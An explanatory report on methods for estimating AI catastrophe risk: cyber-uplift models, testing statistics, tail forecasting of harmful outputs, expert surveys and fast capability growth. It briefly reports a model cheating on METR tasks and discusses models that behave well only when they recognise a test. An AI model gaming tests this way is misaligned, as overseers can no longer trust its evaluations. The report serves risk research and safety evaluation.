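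The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of gangs, than about probabilities, which can't exceed 100%. For quantities, the disagreement grew as the imagined AI became more capable. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the baseline, apparently without noticing, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI capability. On average, the distance between an expert's estimate and the group's was only loosely related to the width of the expert's range, with a correlation of 0.38.

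Each expert had to make fifty estimates twice, which took too long to repeat for all nine scenarios, so the researchers used human experts for one scenario and simulated experts for the other eight. They gave the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 descriptions of five imaginary specialists and asked it to answer as each of them. A human expert then checked the answers for implausible values.

The ransomware scenario allowed a direct comparison between simulated and human experts. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities were often lower, by up to 70%, and such gaps compound when the quantities are multiplied. If the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker and the damage were all 70% too low, the total would be 97% too low, even if the probabilities were exactly right. In the study, the humans'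 estimates of the increase in total risk were sometimes more than ten times those of the simulated experts. The humans' results also had a long upper tail, with an average higher than three-quarters of the simulated outcomes.

Nobody knows which group was closer to the truth, but the simulated experts made one kind of mistake that we can detect without knowing the true uplift. They sometimes predicted less uplift from an AI system that could solve a harder task, even though they were told it could also solve all the easier ones.

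The two scenarios with lower losses deserve suspicion for a similar reason. The simulated experts argued that current AI tools would get in the way of skilled attackers, which is possible. Murray and colleagues give a second explanation, which concerns the ranges. For quantities, they calculate the average from the lowest value $a$, the most likely value $m$ and the highest value $b$:

$$\mu = \frac{a + 4m + b}{6}.$$

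Suppose the baseline damage from an attack is most likely $1 million but could range from $0.1 million to $20 million, with an average of $4 million. A simulated expert raises the most likely figure to $1.2 million but gives a range of only $0.5 million to $3 million, which lowers the average to $1.4 million. The expert meant that attacks would become slightly worse, but the calculation shows average damage falling by two-thirds. Murray and colleagues found that their simulated experts tended to give narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, so part of the apparent benefit may come from the arithmetic.

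No single factor drove the increase in risk across all nine scenarios, and the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest factor. Neither amateurs nor experts consistently gained more from AI. The researchers paired small and large targets to test whether AI lets criminals move up to larger victims. They found no clear sign of this for ransomware and mixed results for infrastructure. When they assumed an AI system that could solve even the hardest tasks in both benchmarks, risk rose well above the October 2025 level.

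### How far to trust the cyber results

Murray and colleagues warn against basing decisions on the exact numbers. They call the results illustrative rather than a forecast, though they consider them useful for comparing risks and setting priorities. The history of the Reactor Safety Study gives some support to this distinction. But Rasmussen's ranking came from records of valves and pumps, whereas eight of these nine scenarios depend on the same language model's estimates of uplift. If that model underestimates more in some scenarios than in others, the ranking will be wrong as well as the totals.

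The researchers assume that every attacker has full access to the AI system's abilities, with no working safeguards, and they leave out any new defences. Both simplifications raise the estimated risk. They also count only economic damage, leave out entirely new kinds of attack and don't model the rarest, largest losses separately, all of which lower it. There is no good way to tell which set of errors is bigger.

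The estimates for "current" AI have also become outdated quickly. In May 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 12.5% of Cybench. The study's October 2025 figure was 55%, from Claude Sonnet 4.5. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that its newer Claude Opus 4.6 had saturated the benchmark, meaning it solved almost all the tasks. The study's BountyBench figure of 12.5% came from an agent running OpenAI's o3, which is now several generations old.

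Murray and colleagues wanted benchmarks with room to measure future progress, but the best models have now saturated Cybench. For the factors that depend on it, the study's estimates for a saturated benchmark now describe these models better than its "current" estimates do. The risk model can't measure further progress, because a system that barely solves the hardest puzzle and one that could do far more both get the top score. To measure that progress, researchers would have to choose a harder benchmark and ask the experts for new estimates.

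### A network built around a threshold

A Bayesian network is a diagram in which arrows show which variables depend on which. Each variable has a table that gives its probabilities for each combination of values of the variables pointing to it. SaferAI draws its attack chains as Bayesian networks. In a separate 2026 paper, Krystal Jackson and other researchers proposed a network for a different purpose, to show whether an AI-enabled cyber threat has crossed a risk threshold, at which point a developer might have to pause a release or submit to an audit. Their network includes defences as well as attacks.

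A simple scenario model has two causal factors: whether an AI system can find new software flaws, and whether companies repair flaws quickly. For each combination of these factors, a table gives the chance that yearly damage exceeds an agreed limit.

| | Fast repairs | Slow repairs |
|---|---|---|
| AI can find new flaws | 5% | 30% |
| AI can't find new flaws | 1% | 4% |

Suppose there is an even chance that the system can find new flaws, and a 60% chance that repairs are fast. Weighting the four cells by these probabilities gives 8.6%. If the threshold is 10%, the developer may go ahead. If a test then shows that the system can find new flaws, the figure rises to 15% and the developer has to stop. If the developer first helps companies to repair flaws, and this raises the chance of fast repairs to 90%, the figure falls to 7.5% and the release can continue.

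A capability threshold would not distinguish the last two cases, because the AI system's ability is the same in both. In the network, better defences lower the estimated risk. This gives the developer a reason to be optimistic about them, so someone independent would need to check the 90%.

SaferAI's chain is useful for deciding which step of an attack to block, while the network is more useful for a yes-or-no decision, where accuracy matters most near the threshold. Applying a threshold also requires a cautious upper estimate of risk. At a workshop Jackson and colleagues held with 22 experts, participants pointed out that many current risk models give something closer to a lower bound, because they cover only a few of the ways harm could happen.

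US aviation rules set a workable threshold by requiring that failures which would prevent safe flight and landing happen less than once in a billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flying. Nobody can test an aircraft for that long, but engineers can test its components and use the results to calculate the failure rate of the whole aircraft. In the toy network, by contrast, all four cells would come from expert judgement.

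The tables also grow quickly. Two yes-or-no causes require four probability estimates, five require 32, and ten require 1,024. A modeller can add realism only by asking experts for more estimates, which they may not be able to give.

### Correlations, feedback and validation

Like some FAIR models, most current AI risk models treat their inputs as independent, which Jackson and colleagues consider rarely justified. An AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. For example, an attack might require three steps, each equally likely to have a 10% or 50% success rate, depending on how much the AI helps. If the three rates are independent, the attack succeeds 2.7% of the time on average. If they are all high or all low, the average is 6.3%. The chance that the attacker has the AI's full help at every step also rises from one in eight to one in two.

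An analyst could estimate these links, but $n$ inputs have $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, so ten inputs have 45. Each pair needs its own evidence, and a badly estimated link may add more error than it removes. SaferAI's method accounts for some of the dependence between inputs, because it ties many steps to the same benchmark score and draws all the factors in one run from the same expert. An expert who thinks AI is powerful will tend to push every factor up together. A model with fewer inputs may still be more reliable than a detailed one, given how little data there is.

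A standard Bayesian network can't represent feedback, such as attackers and defenders adapting to each other, because its arrows can't form a loop. A modeller can get around this by giving every variable a separate copy for each month, but a year then needs twelve copies of each variable. The modeller can also simulate attackers and defenders as individual decision-makers, which requires assumptions about how each behaves. A third option is to keep the simple network and replace it often, but workshop participants doubted that the field had enough people and money to keep up.

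Validation is the hardest of the three problems. Insurers can check a flood model against records of past floods, but there is no such record for the AI catastrophes that these models are meant to help prevent. Even for ordinary cyberattacks, sources differ widely on the damage, and incident databases rarely note whether AI was involved. As more criminals use AI, it also becomes harder to establish a baseline for what they would have achieved without it.

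Jackson and colleagues suggest building several models with different assumptions and comparing the results. If the same safeguard comes out best in every model, a decision-maker can have more confidence in it, even if the models' damage estimates differ. They compare this to weather forecasting, where forecasters combine models and give more weight to those with a better record. Unlike weather forecasters, however, AI risk modellers don't learn every day which models were right. Their models may also produce similar results because they share the same errors. If five teams all use the same language model as their simulated expert, its mistakes will appear in all five results.

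Researchers can at least test individual steps in a scenario. In an uplift trial, they might give one group of novice hackers an AI model, withhold it from another, and count how many in each group complete a task. If experts had estimated that the model would raise the success rate at that step from 20% to 30%, the trial could show that they were badly wrong. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that such trials are expensive and that some are practically impossible, since researchers can't recruit elite state hackers to spy on a real target with and without AI. Trials also measure only existing systems, so estimates for more capable ones still depend on the experts.

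## Estimating probabilities from tests and expert judgement

Every step in a risk model needs a probability. Analysts can estimate it by testing an AI model many times and counting its failures, or by asking experts. Counting works well for common failures, but rare ones require a very large number of tests.

### What clean tests can rule out

If an AI model fails with probability $p$ each time someone uses it, the chance of no failures in $n$ independent tests is $(1-p)^n$. Say a developer runs 3,000 tests and all of them are clean. A failure rate of 1 in 100 is then out of the question, because a model that bad would pass 3,000 tests in a row less than once in a trillion attempts. A rate of 1 in 10,000 remains perfectly possible, since such a model would pass 74% of the time. Statisticians usually draw the line at the rate that would give a clean run only 5% of the time:

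$$(1-p)^n = 0.05.$$

For small $p$, the natural logarithm of $1-p$ is very close to $-p$, so

$$p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

This is the rule of three: after $n$ clean tests, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about $3/n$.

| Clean tests | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in a billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10 million |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 million |
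| 3 million | 1 in 1 million | 1,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in 1 billion | 1 |

The last column doesn't predict the number of failures. After 3,000 clean tests, the true failure rate may be far below 1 in 1,000, but the tests can't show that it is.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this kind of arithmetic to red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful answers. A model that gives harmful answers to 1% of prompts would have only about a 0.5% chance of giving none on AdvBench, a benchmark with 520 prompts, so a clean result is strong evidence against a rate that high. But a model with a rate of 0.1% would have a 59% chance of a clean result, and a model with a rate of 0.05% would have a 77% chance, so the benchmark hardly helps to distinguish them.

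Kaur recommends more discriminating tests, because bigger benchmarks soon become impractical. In Kaur's hypothetical example, a red team can break nine out of ten unsafe models but only one out of ten safe ones. If it fails to break a new model, the odds that the model is safe rise ninefold. It would take about 4,400 ordinary prompts to get that much evidence if the choice were between rates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000. To measure a red team's real success rates, testers would need a collection of models already known to be safe or unsafe, which nobody has for catastrophic misuse.

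### Software that nobody can test for long enough

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) describes this limit for flight software that must fail no more than once in a billion ten-hour missions. Engineers running one copy continuously would wait an average of 1.14 million years for the first failure, or 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies in parallel.

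Butler and Finelli also checked whether engineers could save time by fixing bugs as they found them and extrapolating the improvement. In one experimental program, the failure rate per input fell from 98% to less than 0.1% over the first six bugs. A line fitted to those figures implied that testers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and that the last would take about 340,000 years to appear.

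*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains why progress slows down so much. Faults that cause frequent failures show up early, so testers rarely meet the ones that remain. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and developers can only become confident that it hasn't by running the software for a long time again. AI developers face the same problem whenever they retrain a model.

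Littlewood and Strigini also insist that tests be statistically representative of real use. The same operating system can be reliable at one site and unreliable at another because people use it differently. Similarly, testing a chatbot on three billion questions from schoolchildren would reveal little about how it responds to a skilled chemist who wants to make a poison.

Testing can support more modest claims. For the software that shuts down the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in an emergency, British assessors used a target of one failure in 10,000 demands. Showing with 99% confidence that the failure probability is below $p$ takes about $4.6/p$ tests without a failure. For this target, that is about 46,000 tests, which is within the range of 10,000 to 100,000 given in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022).

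Some software is simple enough for engineers to believe that it contains no dangerous faults at all. Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, show how this belief helps. If $F$ is the probability that the software is free of faults, and $p$ is its failure rate if it isn't, then

$$P(\text{no failure in } n \text{ uses}) = F + (1-F)(1-p)^n.$$

With $F$ at 90%, the chance of never seeing a failure is at least 90%, however many times people use the software.

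Developers can't use this argument for current language models. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small models on 313 harmful requests. All five had been trained to refuse such requests. One model, Llama-3.1-8B, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each once and always chose the most likely next word. When it chose words at random according to their probabilities and answered each request 10,000 times, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. Larger models may do better, but it is hard to call a model fault-free when it picks its words partly by chance.

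AI developers can run tests much faster than aircraft engineers can. Language models already answer billions of queries a day, so running three billion test prompts is conceivable. Someone would still have to grade the answers, and an automatic grader that wrongly flagged one answer in 10,000 would leave people with 300,000 false alarms to check.

### Extrapolating from the most dangerous prompts

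In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to use far fewer tests. Most of them worked at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. They estimate the probability that a prompt would produce a harmful answer, rather than recording only whether it did. These probabilities show which prompts came closest to producing one, even if no test fails.

They then look at how the highest probability grows as the number of prompts increases. If the most dangerous of $n$ prompts has probability $p$ of producing the behaviour, they define its score as

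$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$$

and assume that, far enough into the tail, $\psi$ rises in a straight line with $\ln n$. This assumption comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar extremes. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it.

A simplified example uses two points instead of ten:

| Number of prompts | Chance that the most dangerous one produces a harmful answer | |
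|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1 million | measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | measured |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 | forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 | forecast |

If the second measurement had been 1 in 100,000, the last forecast would have been about 1 in 3,000. Using ten points makes the forecast steadier, but Jones and colleagues acknowledge that it still depends on which prompts happen to be in the test.

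To check the method, the researchers used between 100 and 1,000 prompts to forecast how dangerous the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 prompts would be. The prompts asked Claude models how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. This difference matters because a low forecast gives a developer false confidence. But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, those that missed by more than a factor of ten were off by a factor of at least 3,000 on average.

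Most of these experiments measured the probability of one exact sentence of instructions, which is quick to compute. A model could give equally dangerous instructions in different words, and Angell and colleagues criticise relying on such hand-made proxies. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues let the model write whole answers and searched them for a key word. In 75% of cases, they correctly forecast whether any prompt would succeed more than half the time.

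The method also assumes that real users will send the same kinds of prompts as the testers, and Jones and colleagues didn't test it on attackers who learn from failed attempts. Their largest forecasts covered a thousand times as many prompts as the test, but a popular service could need forecasts for millions of times as many.

Angell and colleagues offer a faster way to measure the probability that a single prompt produces a harmful answer. They alter a model's internals so that it misbehaves often, collect its harmful answers, and calculate how much less likely the original model is to write each one. If the altered model gives harmful answers 20% of the time, and the original is 2,000 times less likely to write them, the original's rate is 1 in 10,000. About 500 answers are enough to estimate a rate that low. Because the method requires access to the model's internals, outside testers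 can't use it on most commercial models.

They also found that rewording a prompt in harmless-looking ways could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) reports a similar problem with answers that consume extreme amounts of computing power. Its estimates for 12 language models varied substantially with the model and the mix of prompts. A developer who quotes a rate for a rare behaviour therefore needs to state whose prompts it applies to. Even an accurate rate covers only the model's answer, so a risk estimate must also include the chance that someone acts on that answer and succeeds.

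### Certifying a failure rate

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose certifying AI systems with a process modelled on aviation certification. A public authority first decides how often a system may fail and under what conditions that limit applies. The developer then has to show by statistical testing that the system stays within the limit. This usefully separates a value judgement, which elected governments ought to make, from a measurement.

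A car that has to recognise pedestrians illustrates the testing method. Testers take a photograph that the system classifies correctly and make a thousand slightly altered copies, for example with glare or a scratched lens. For each copy, they record the system's confidence in the wrong answer it rates most likely. Suppose this confidence averages 10%, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and the system makes a mistake if it reaches 50%. That threshold is eight standard deviations above the average, so if the values follow a bell curve, fewer than one copy in a quadrillion should cause a mistake. The testers repeat this for many photographs, average the results and add a margin for sampling error.

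By the rule of three, a thousand copies without a failure would support a limit of only 3 in 1,000. Levy and Perl's method reaches a lower limit by assuming that the bell curve still holds far beyond anything the testers saw. Goldman Sachs's risk models relied on a similar assumption in 2007. The method does test whether the results fit a bell curve, but a thousand samples contain almost no information about results eight standard deviations from the mean. Levy and Perl acknowledge that random sampling could miss a narrow region in which the system fails catastrophically.

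The method performed well where researchers could check it. On small aircraft collision-avoidance networks of about 300 artificial neurons, it produced estimates within 1% of exact calculations in minutes instead of hours. When researchers tested it on language models by adding typing errors to sentences, the results often failed the check for a bell curve, so the formal guarantee did not apply. The estimates were still close, for example 94.44% against a true value of 94.61%. That error of 0.17 percentage points is small for most purposes, but more than a million times larger than a probability of one in a billion.

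Levy and Perl's main example is an automatic braking system that may fail at most once in a billion hours. It shows how the procedure would work, but they didn't certify a real system. They write that a developer can calculate the necessary number of samples in advance from Hoeffding's inequality, a formula that limits how far an average is likely to stray from the truth. For a margin of error $t$ and 99% confidence, it gives

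$$n = \frac{\ln 100}{2t^2}.$$

With $t$ at one in a billion, $n$ is about 2.3 billion billion. A computer testing a million photographs a second would take more than 70,000 years. The rule of three requires far fewer tests because it applies only when there are no failures.

The certificate also doesn't cover deliberate attacks or conditions outside the agreed range. It could suit a camera that has one job and a measurable amount of glare, if the authority accepted a less ambitious limit. It would be of little use for a general-purpose chatbot, which has open-ended uses and faces deliberate attacks.

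### When the test result itself is in doubt

All these calculations assume that testers can tell a pass from a failure. METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, reports a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. In 2026, METR gave three time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model had cheated on some tasks. The estimate was 11.3 hours when METR scored those attempts most strictly, 71 hours with more lenient scoring, and more than 270 hours with the most lenient scoring.

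Both extremes are reasonable, because cheating should count as failure for someone who wants to know whether the model can do honest work, while a clever cheat might reasonably count as a sign of ability for someone worried about what the model could do to a badly protected computer. But the highest value is at least 24 times the lowest, and a risk model that used a time horizon as an input would carry that difference into its calculations. METR also considers its current tasks unreliable for measuring time horizons above 16 hours.

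Models can sometimes recognise that they are being tested and behave differently. Running more tests doesn't solve this. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10% chance that a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, and that it recognises every test. Such a model would pass them all, as a safe one would, so after a million clean results the analyst should still put the chance at 10% or more. Kaur makes a similar point: if a model decides once how to behave under test, all the results depend on that decision, so they aren't independent evidence.

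Trials with people avoid some of these problems because they measure what someone achieves with the model's help. In the summer of 2025, researchers gave 153 novices a series of laboratory tasks that resembled the steps for building a virus, and randomly assigned them to use either AI models or only the internet. Only 5.2% of those with AI and 6.6% of those without it completed the core series. When the researchers pooled results across tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

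This result is compatible with AI making novices anywhere from a quarter less likely to succeed to more than twice as likely. The uncertainty grows if an attack has several steps. If AI affects three steps equally, the overall chance of success could be between 0.4 and 18 times its value without AI, with a central estimate of 2.7 times. An 18-fold increase is possible only if success was rare without AI.

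Even so, the trial is among the best evidence available, because it measured people doing laboratory work rather than models answering exam questions. Its results suggest that mid-2025 models are unlikely to have a very large effect on novices. But those models are now out of date, and another such trial would also take months.

### Asking 272 experts

When tests can't supply a probability, analysts usually ask experts. SaferAI did this for one type of ransomware attack. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a Delphi study led from MIT, did it for 24 categories of AI risk. Its 272 experts came from 37 countries and worked in universities, companies, governments and civil society. They first answered in September 2025, then saw one another's answers and reasons and could revise their own in October and November. All three rounds were completed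 by 214 of them.

For each risk they knew about, the experts estimated the probability of five levels of harm within five years, from negligible to catastrophic, by dividing 100 percentage points among the levels. They did this for two futures. In "business as usual", organisations and governments continue their existing practices without adding measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to address the risks. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, a cost of more than $100 billion, or intangible damage on the scale of a civilisation, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide.

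Under business as usual, the average probability of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. These are the five that the experts rated most severe overall:

| Risk | Business as usual (95% interval) | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
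| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |

The intervals show how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts, not how far the experts might be from the truth. An average can also hide wide disagreement. If nine experts say 2% and one says 90%, the average is nearly 11%, which none of them believes. Saeri and colleagues report that their experts disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophe.

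The definition of catastrophe makes the percentages harder to interpret. American regulators typically value preventing one death at around $10 million, which would put a million deaths at about $10 trillion, a hundred times the financial threshold of $100 billion. An expert who imagined a very expensive series of cyberattacks and another who imagined a pandemic could both answer "20%". The scale also has a gap, since a loss of $50 billion is too large for "severe" and too small for "catastrophic". The gap appeared when the researchers raised the threshold for catastrophe from $10 billion, after pilot tests showed that some AI-related harms already cost more than that each year.

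Adding or multiplying these percentages would be wrong because the risks can overlap. An AI-designed disease could count under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks", and "competitive dynamics" could be among its causes. If 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. If the risks overlapped completely, it would be 10%. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask the experts for an overall probability, and they warn readers not to infer one.

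The sample may lean towards people who are worried about AI. The researchers could track invitations to 826 experts, of whom 163 (20%) took part, and others put themselves forward. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people assessed each one. Someone who has studied a risk for years may understand it better, but may also have chosen to study it because it seemed alarming.

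According to the website for MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 18 of the 24 risks "carry ≥10% probability" of catastrophic outcomes. The paper is more careful, presenting the figures as a summary of what experts believe without claiming that they match real-world frequencies. Saeri and colleagues point out that many systems for managing risk would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe in five years as intolerable. Even if the experts' figures were ten times too high, a 1% chance would still deserve serious attention. The study is less useful for deciding which risk to tackle first, because the five risks in the table had almost identical average severity scores, between 3.44 and 3.49 out of 5.

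### How accurate forecasters have been

One way to judge forecasters is to check their earlier predictions. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament for subject experts and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record on short-term questions. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The estimates differed by a factor of about eight even after the two groups had months to discuss their reasons.

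Some of their short-term forecasts can now be checked. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and the experts 8.6%, that an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI systems reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. Both groups also underestimated progress on several AI benchmarks, the superforecasters by more. In 2026, the institute reported that the median expert on a newer panel also seemed to be substantially underestimating progress.

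The superforecasters' general record is therefore a poor reason to prefer their low estimate of AI risk. But their errors about how fast AI would improve don't show that the experts' 3% is right or too low, because the chance of extinction also depends on what people do with AI and how well safeguards work.

### Whether existential-risk probabilities should guide policy

In a 2024 essay, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to inform policy. An existential risk is one that could end humanity or permanently ruin its future. They considered three ways to justify such an estimate. An insurer can count past cases, but none are similar enough to human extinction by AI. An astronomer can calculate an asteroid's path from the laws of physics, but no comparable theory predicts what advanced AI will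 do. That leaves personal judgement, which they did not consider a good reason for a government to impose large burdens on people.

They also argue that nobody can show skill at forecasting such rare events. Suppose two forecasters each assess a hundred unrelated disasters, all with a true probability of one in a million. One gives the correct figure every time and the other always says 1%. Almost certainly, none of the disasters happens. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, gives 0 to a perfect forecaster and 0.25 to someone who always says 50%. It gives 0.0001 to the forecaster who said 1%, even though that estimate was 10,000 times too high. A good record on elections and wars is therefore very little evidence of whether a forecaster makes this kind of error.

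Defenders of such estimates reply that a government's decisions imply a probability even if it refuses to state one. Suppose a safety law costs $1 billion a year and would halve the yearly chance of a $1 trillion disaster. Judged by average costs and benefits alone, the law is worth having if that chance is above 0.2%. A government that rejects it as too expensive is acting as if the chance were lower. Writing the number down at least lets other people challenge it.

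The reply is right that refusing to estimate isn't neutral, but that doesn't make any particular estimate more reliable. A government's choice implies only that the probability is above or below 0.2%, and if credible estimates run from 0.01% to 10%, they don't settle which. Officials would then be more honest if they published the 0.2% threshold and explained why they think the risk is higher or lower, rather than adopting one expert's figure. They could also look for cheaper laws, since a law that worked equally well and cost $10 million a year would be worth having at any probability above 0.002%.

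Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is most convincing for extinction, where nobody will ever collect a record of successes and failures. It is much weaker for forecasts that someone can check within a year or two, such as how many companies will report AI-assisted break-ins or how many novices will finish a laboratory task. Forecasters who do well on those questions deserve some trust on the individual steps that could lead to a catastrophe, although they haven't shown that they can predict the catastrophe itself.

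## Features of AI development that resist quantification

With enough money and access, researchers could collect some of the evidence that AI risk estimates lack. Other gaps come from the way companies build, sell and replace AI models, and more data wouldn't close them. Jackson and colleagues name three traits that set AI apart from older safety-critical industries: a model's capabilities are open-ended, they can improve suddenly, and the harm the model does depends heavily on people and circumstances. Opaque models, permanent harms and developers' own interests also make the risk harder to quantify.

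### A list of hazards that keeps growing

A risk estimate needs a list of scenarios. Under safety standards, the manufacturer states what a product is for, and the assessor works out what could go wrong in that use and in foreseeable misuse. But a general-purpose model has no single intended use. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) adds that a model's abilities depend on how people prompt it and which tools they connect to it. The paper also found that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

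Researchers at MIT have collected published lists of AI risks in one database, the AI Risk Repository. In August 2024, it held more than 700 risks from 43 taxonomies (OODA Loop, *MIT releases comprehensive database of AI risks*, 2024). A single update added nine taxonomies and about 200 categories of risk (MIT AI Risk Repository, *Repository Update*, 2025). By March 2026, the database held 1,725 risks from 74 taxonomies (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, *The AI risk repository*, 2026). Many entries overlap, so the increase of roughly 1,000 entries doesn't represent 1,000 new harms.

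Published lists of AI risks vary widely in length and content. For *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024) reviewed 86 academic papers and recorded the risks they discussed, without judging how plausible those risks were. Their categories include environmental damage, discrimination, and harm to animals and to AI systems that might be able to suffer. None of these is among the four systemic risks in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and harmful manipulation. In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) compared published overviews of catastrophic risk and found their coverage and categories "fairly subjective".

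| List | What it contains | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Repository | Risks from 74 taxonomies | 1,725 |
| Uuk and colleagues | Systemic risks in academic papers | 13 |
| Chin | Commonly discussed catastrophic risks | 6 |
| EU code of practice | Systemic risks from general-purpose AI | 4 |
| Frontier Model Forum, an industry body | Threats its members agree on | 3 |

Two analysts could therefore each add up their own list correctly and get totals that mean different things.

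Ecologists estimate how many animals they haven't seen by comparing two independent samples. The same method could estimate how many AI harms a list is missing, but it would require a second team to compile its own list independently. Suppose one team lists 50 harms and the other lists 40, with 20 appearing on both lists. The second team found 40% of the first team's harms, so its 40 harms are probably about 40% of all harms, which puts the total at about 100. The two lists together contain 70, so about 30 would be missing from both. If only 10 harms appeared on both lists, the estimated total would be 200, with 120 missing.

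Nobody can reliably count how many AI harms appear on more than one team's list. Slattery and colleagues point out that people may use the same word for different problems and different words for the same problem. The teams also read each other's work, which increases the overlap between their lists and makes the estimate of missing harms too low. Consistent terms would make it easier to match harms across lists. But no amount of data could show that a list is complete, because new models gain abilities that didn't exist when people wrote it.

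### Abilities that change faster than the evidence

Even for a scenario on the list, the probability may change before anyone can measure it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether AI models can find and exploit weaknesses in practice computer systems. Like METR, it measures progress with a time horizon, but at an 80% success rate instead of 50%. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this horizon was doubling every eight months, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. In February 2026, it cut the estimate to 4.7 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then substantially exceeded both trends.

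At the slower pace, a one-hour time horizon grows to 2.8 hours after one year and 8 hours after two. At the faster pace, it grows to 5.9 hours and about 34 hours over the same periods. Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, used different tests and got a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

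AISI's trend doesn't depend on any one model, since leaving out a single model moves the February estimate only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The measurements of the newest models are much weaker. Only six tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, so the tests can't show where it would start to fail. AISI also limits how much text a model may process on each task, because without the limit the models succeed too often for AISI to calculate a time horizon. An assessment can go out of date even without a new product, as when a later version of Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack that no model had finished before.

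Evidence about actual harm arrives more slowly. Anthropic expects to publish a full report on the risks of its models every three to six months. If time horizons double every 4.7 months, they grow by a factor of 1.6 to 2.4 between reports. Anthropic published its assessment of Claude Opus 4.8 on 28 May 2026 and its assessment of the successor, Opus 5, on 24 July. That left eight weeks to study how people used Opus 4.8 before Opus 5 appeared.

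Years without a disaster are also less reassuring if the danger is growing. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, argues that the absence of a disaster so far only modestly offsets the underlying rise in risk. A simple calculation supports him. Suppose the yearly chance of a disaster starts at 0.1%. The chance of five years without one is 99.5% if the risk stays constant and 97% if it doubles every year, so five such years barely help to tell the two cases apart. Yet in the sixth year the risk is 0.1% in the first case and 3.2% in the second.

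Harder tests would help with this problem, and so would quicker studies, because data that takes years to collect would mostly describe models that people no longer use. A longer time horizon also doesn't translate directly into more harm, since AISI's results don't show how the models would perform against well-defended systems.

### Models that nobody designed part by part

Fault trees need failure rates for parts, and a language model has no parts of that kind. Touzet and colleagues explain that developers "grow" a model instead of building it to a blueprint. The developers supply data and computing power, and an automatic procedure adjusts billions or trillions of numbers to improve the model's output. No engineer decides which of those numbers will help the model recognise a dangerous request. A web search engine is complicated too, but its developers can explain what individual files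 and lines of code do.

Test results are also harder to apply to new conditions without a blueprint. An engineer who knows why a steel bolt holds at 20°C can calculate whether it will hold at −40°C, but a tester who has seen a model refuse a request a thousand times has no comparable theory for predicting its response to a rewording. Ziosi and colleagues report that small changes in wording or test procedure can alter results substantially, which makes it difficult to compare models or track one model over time.

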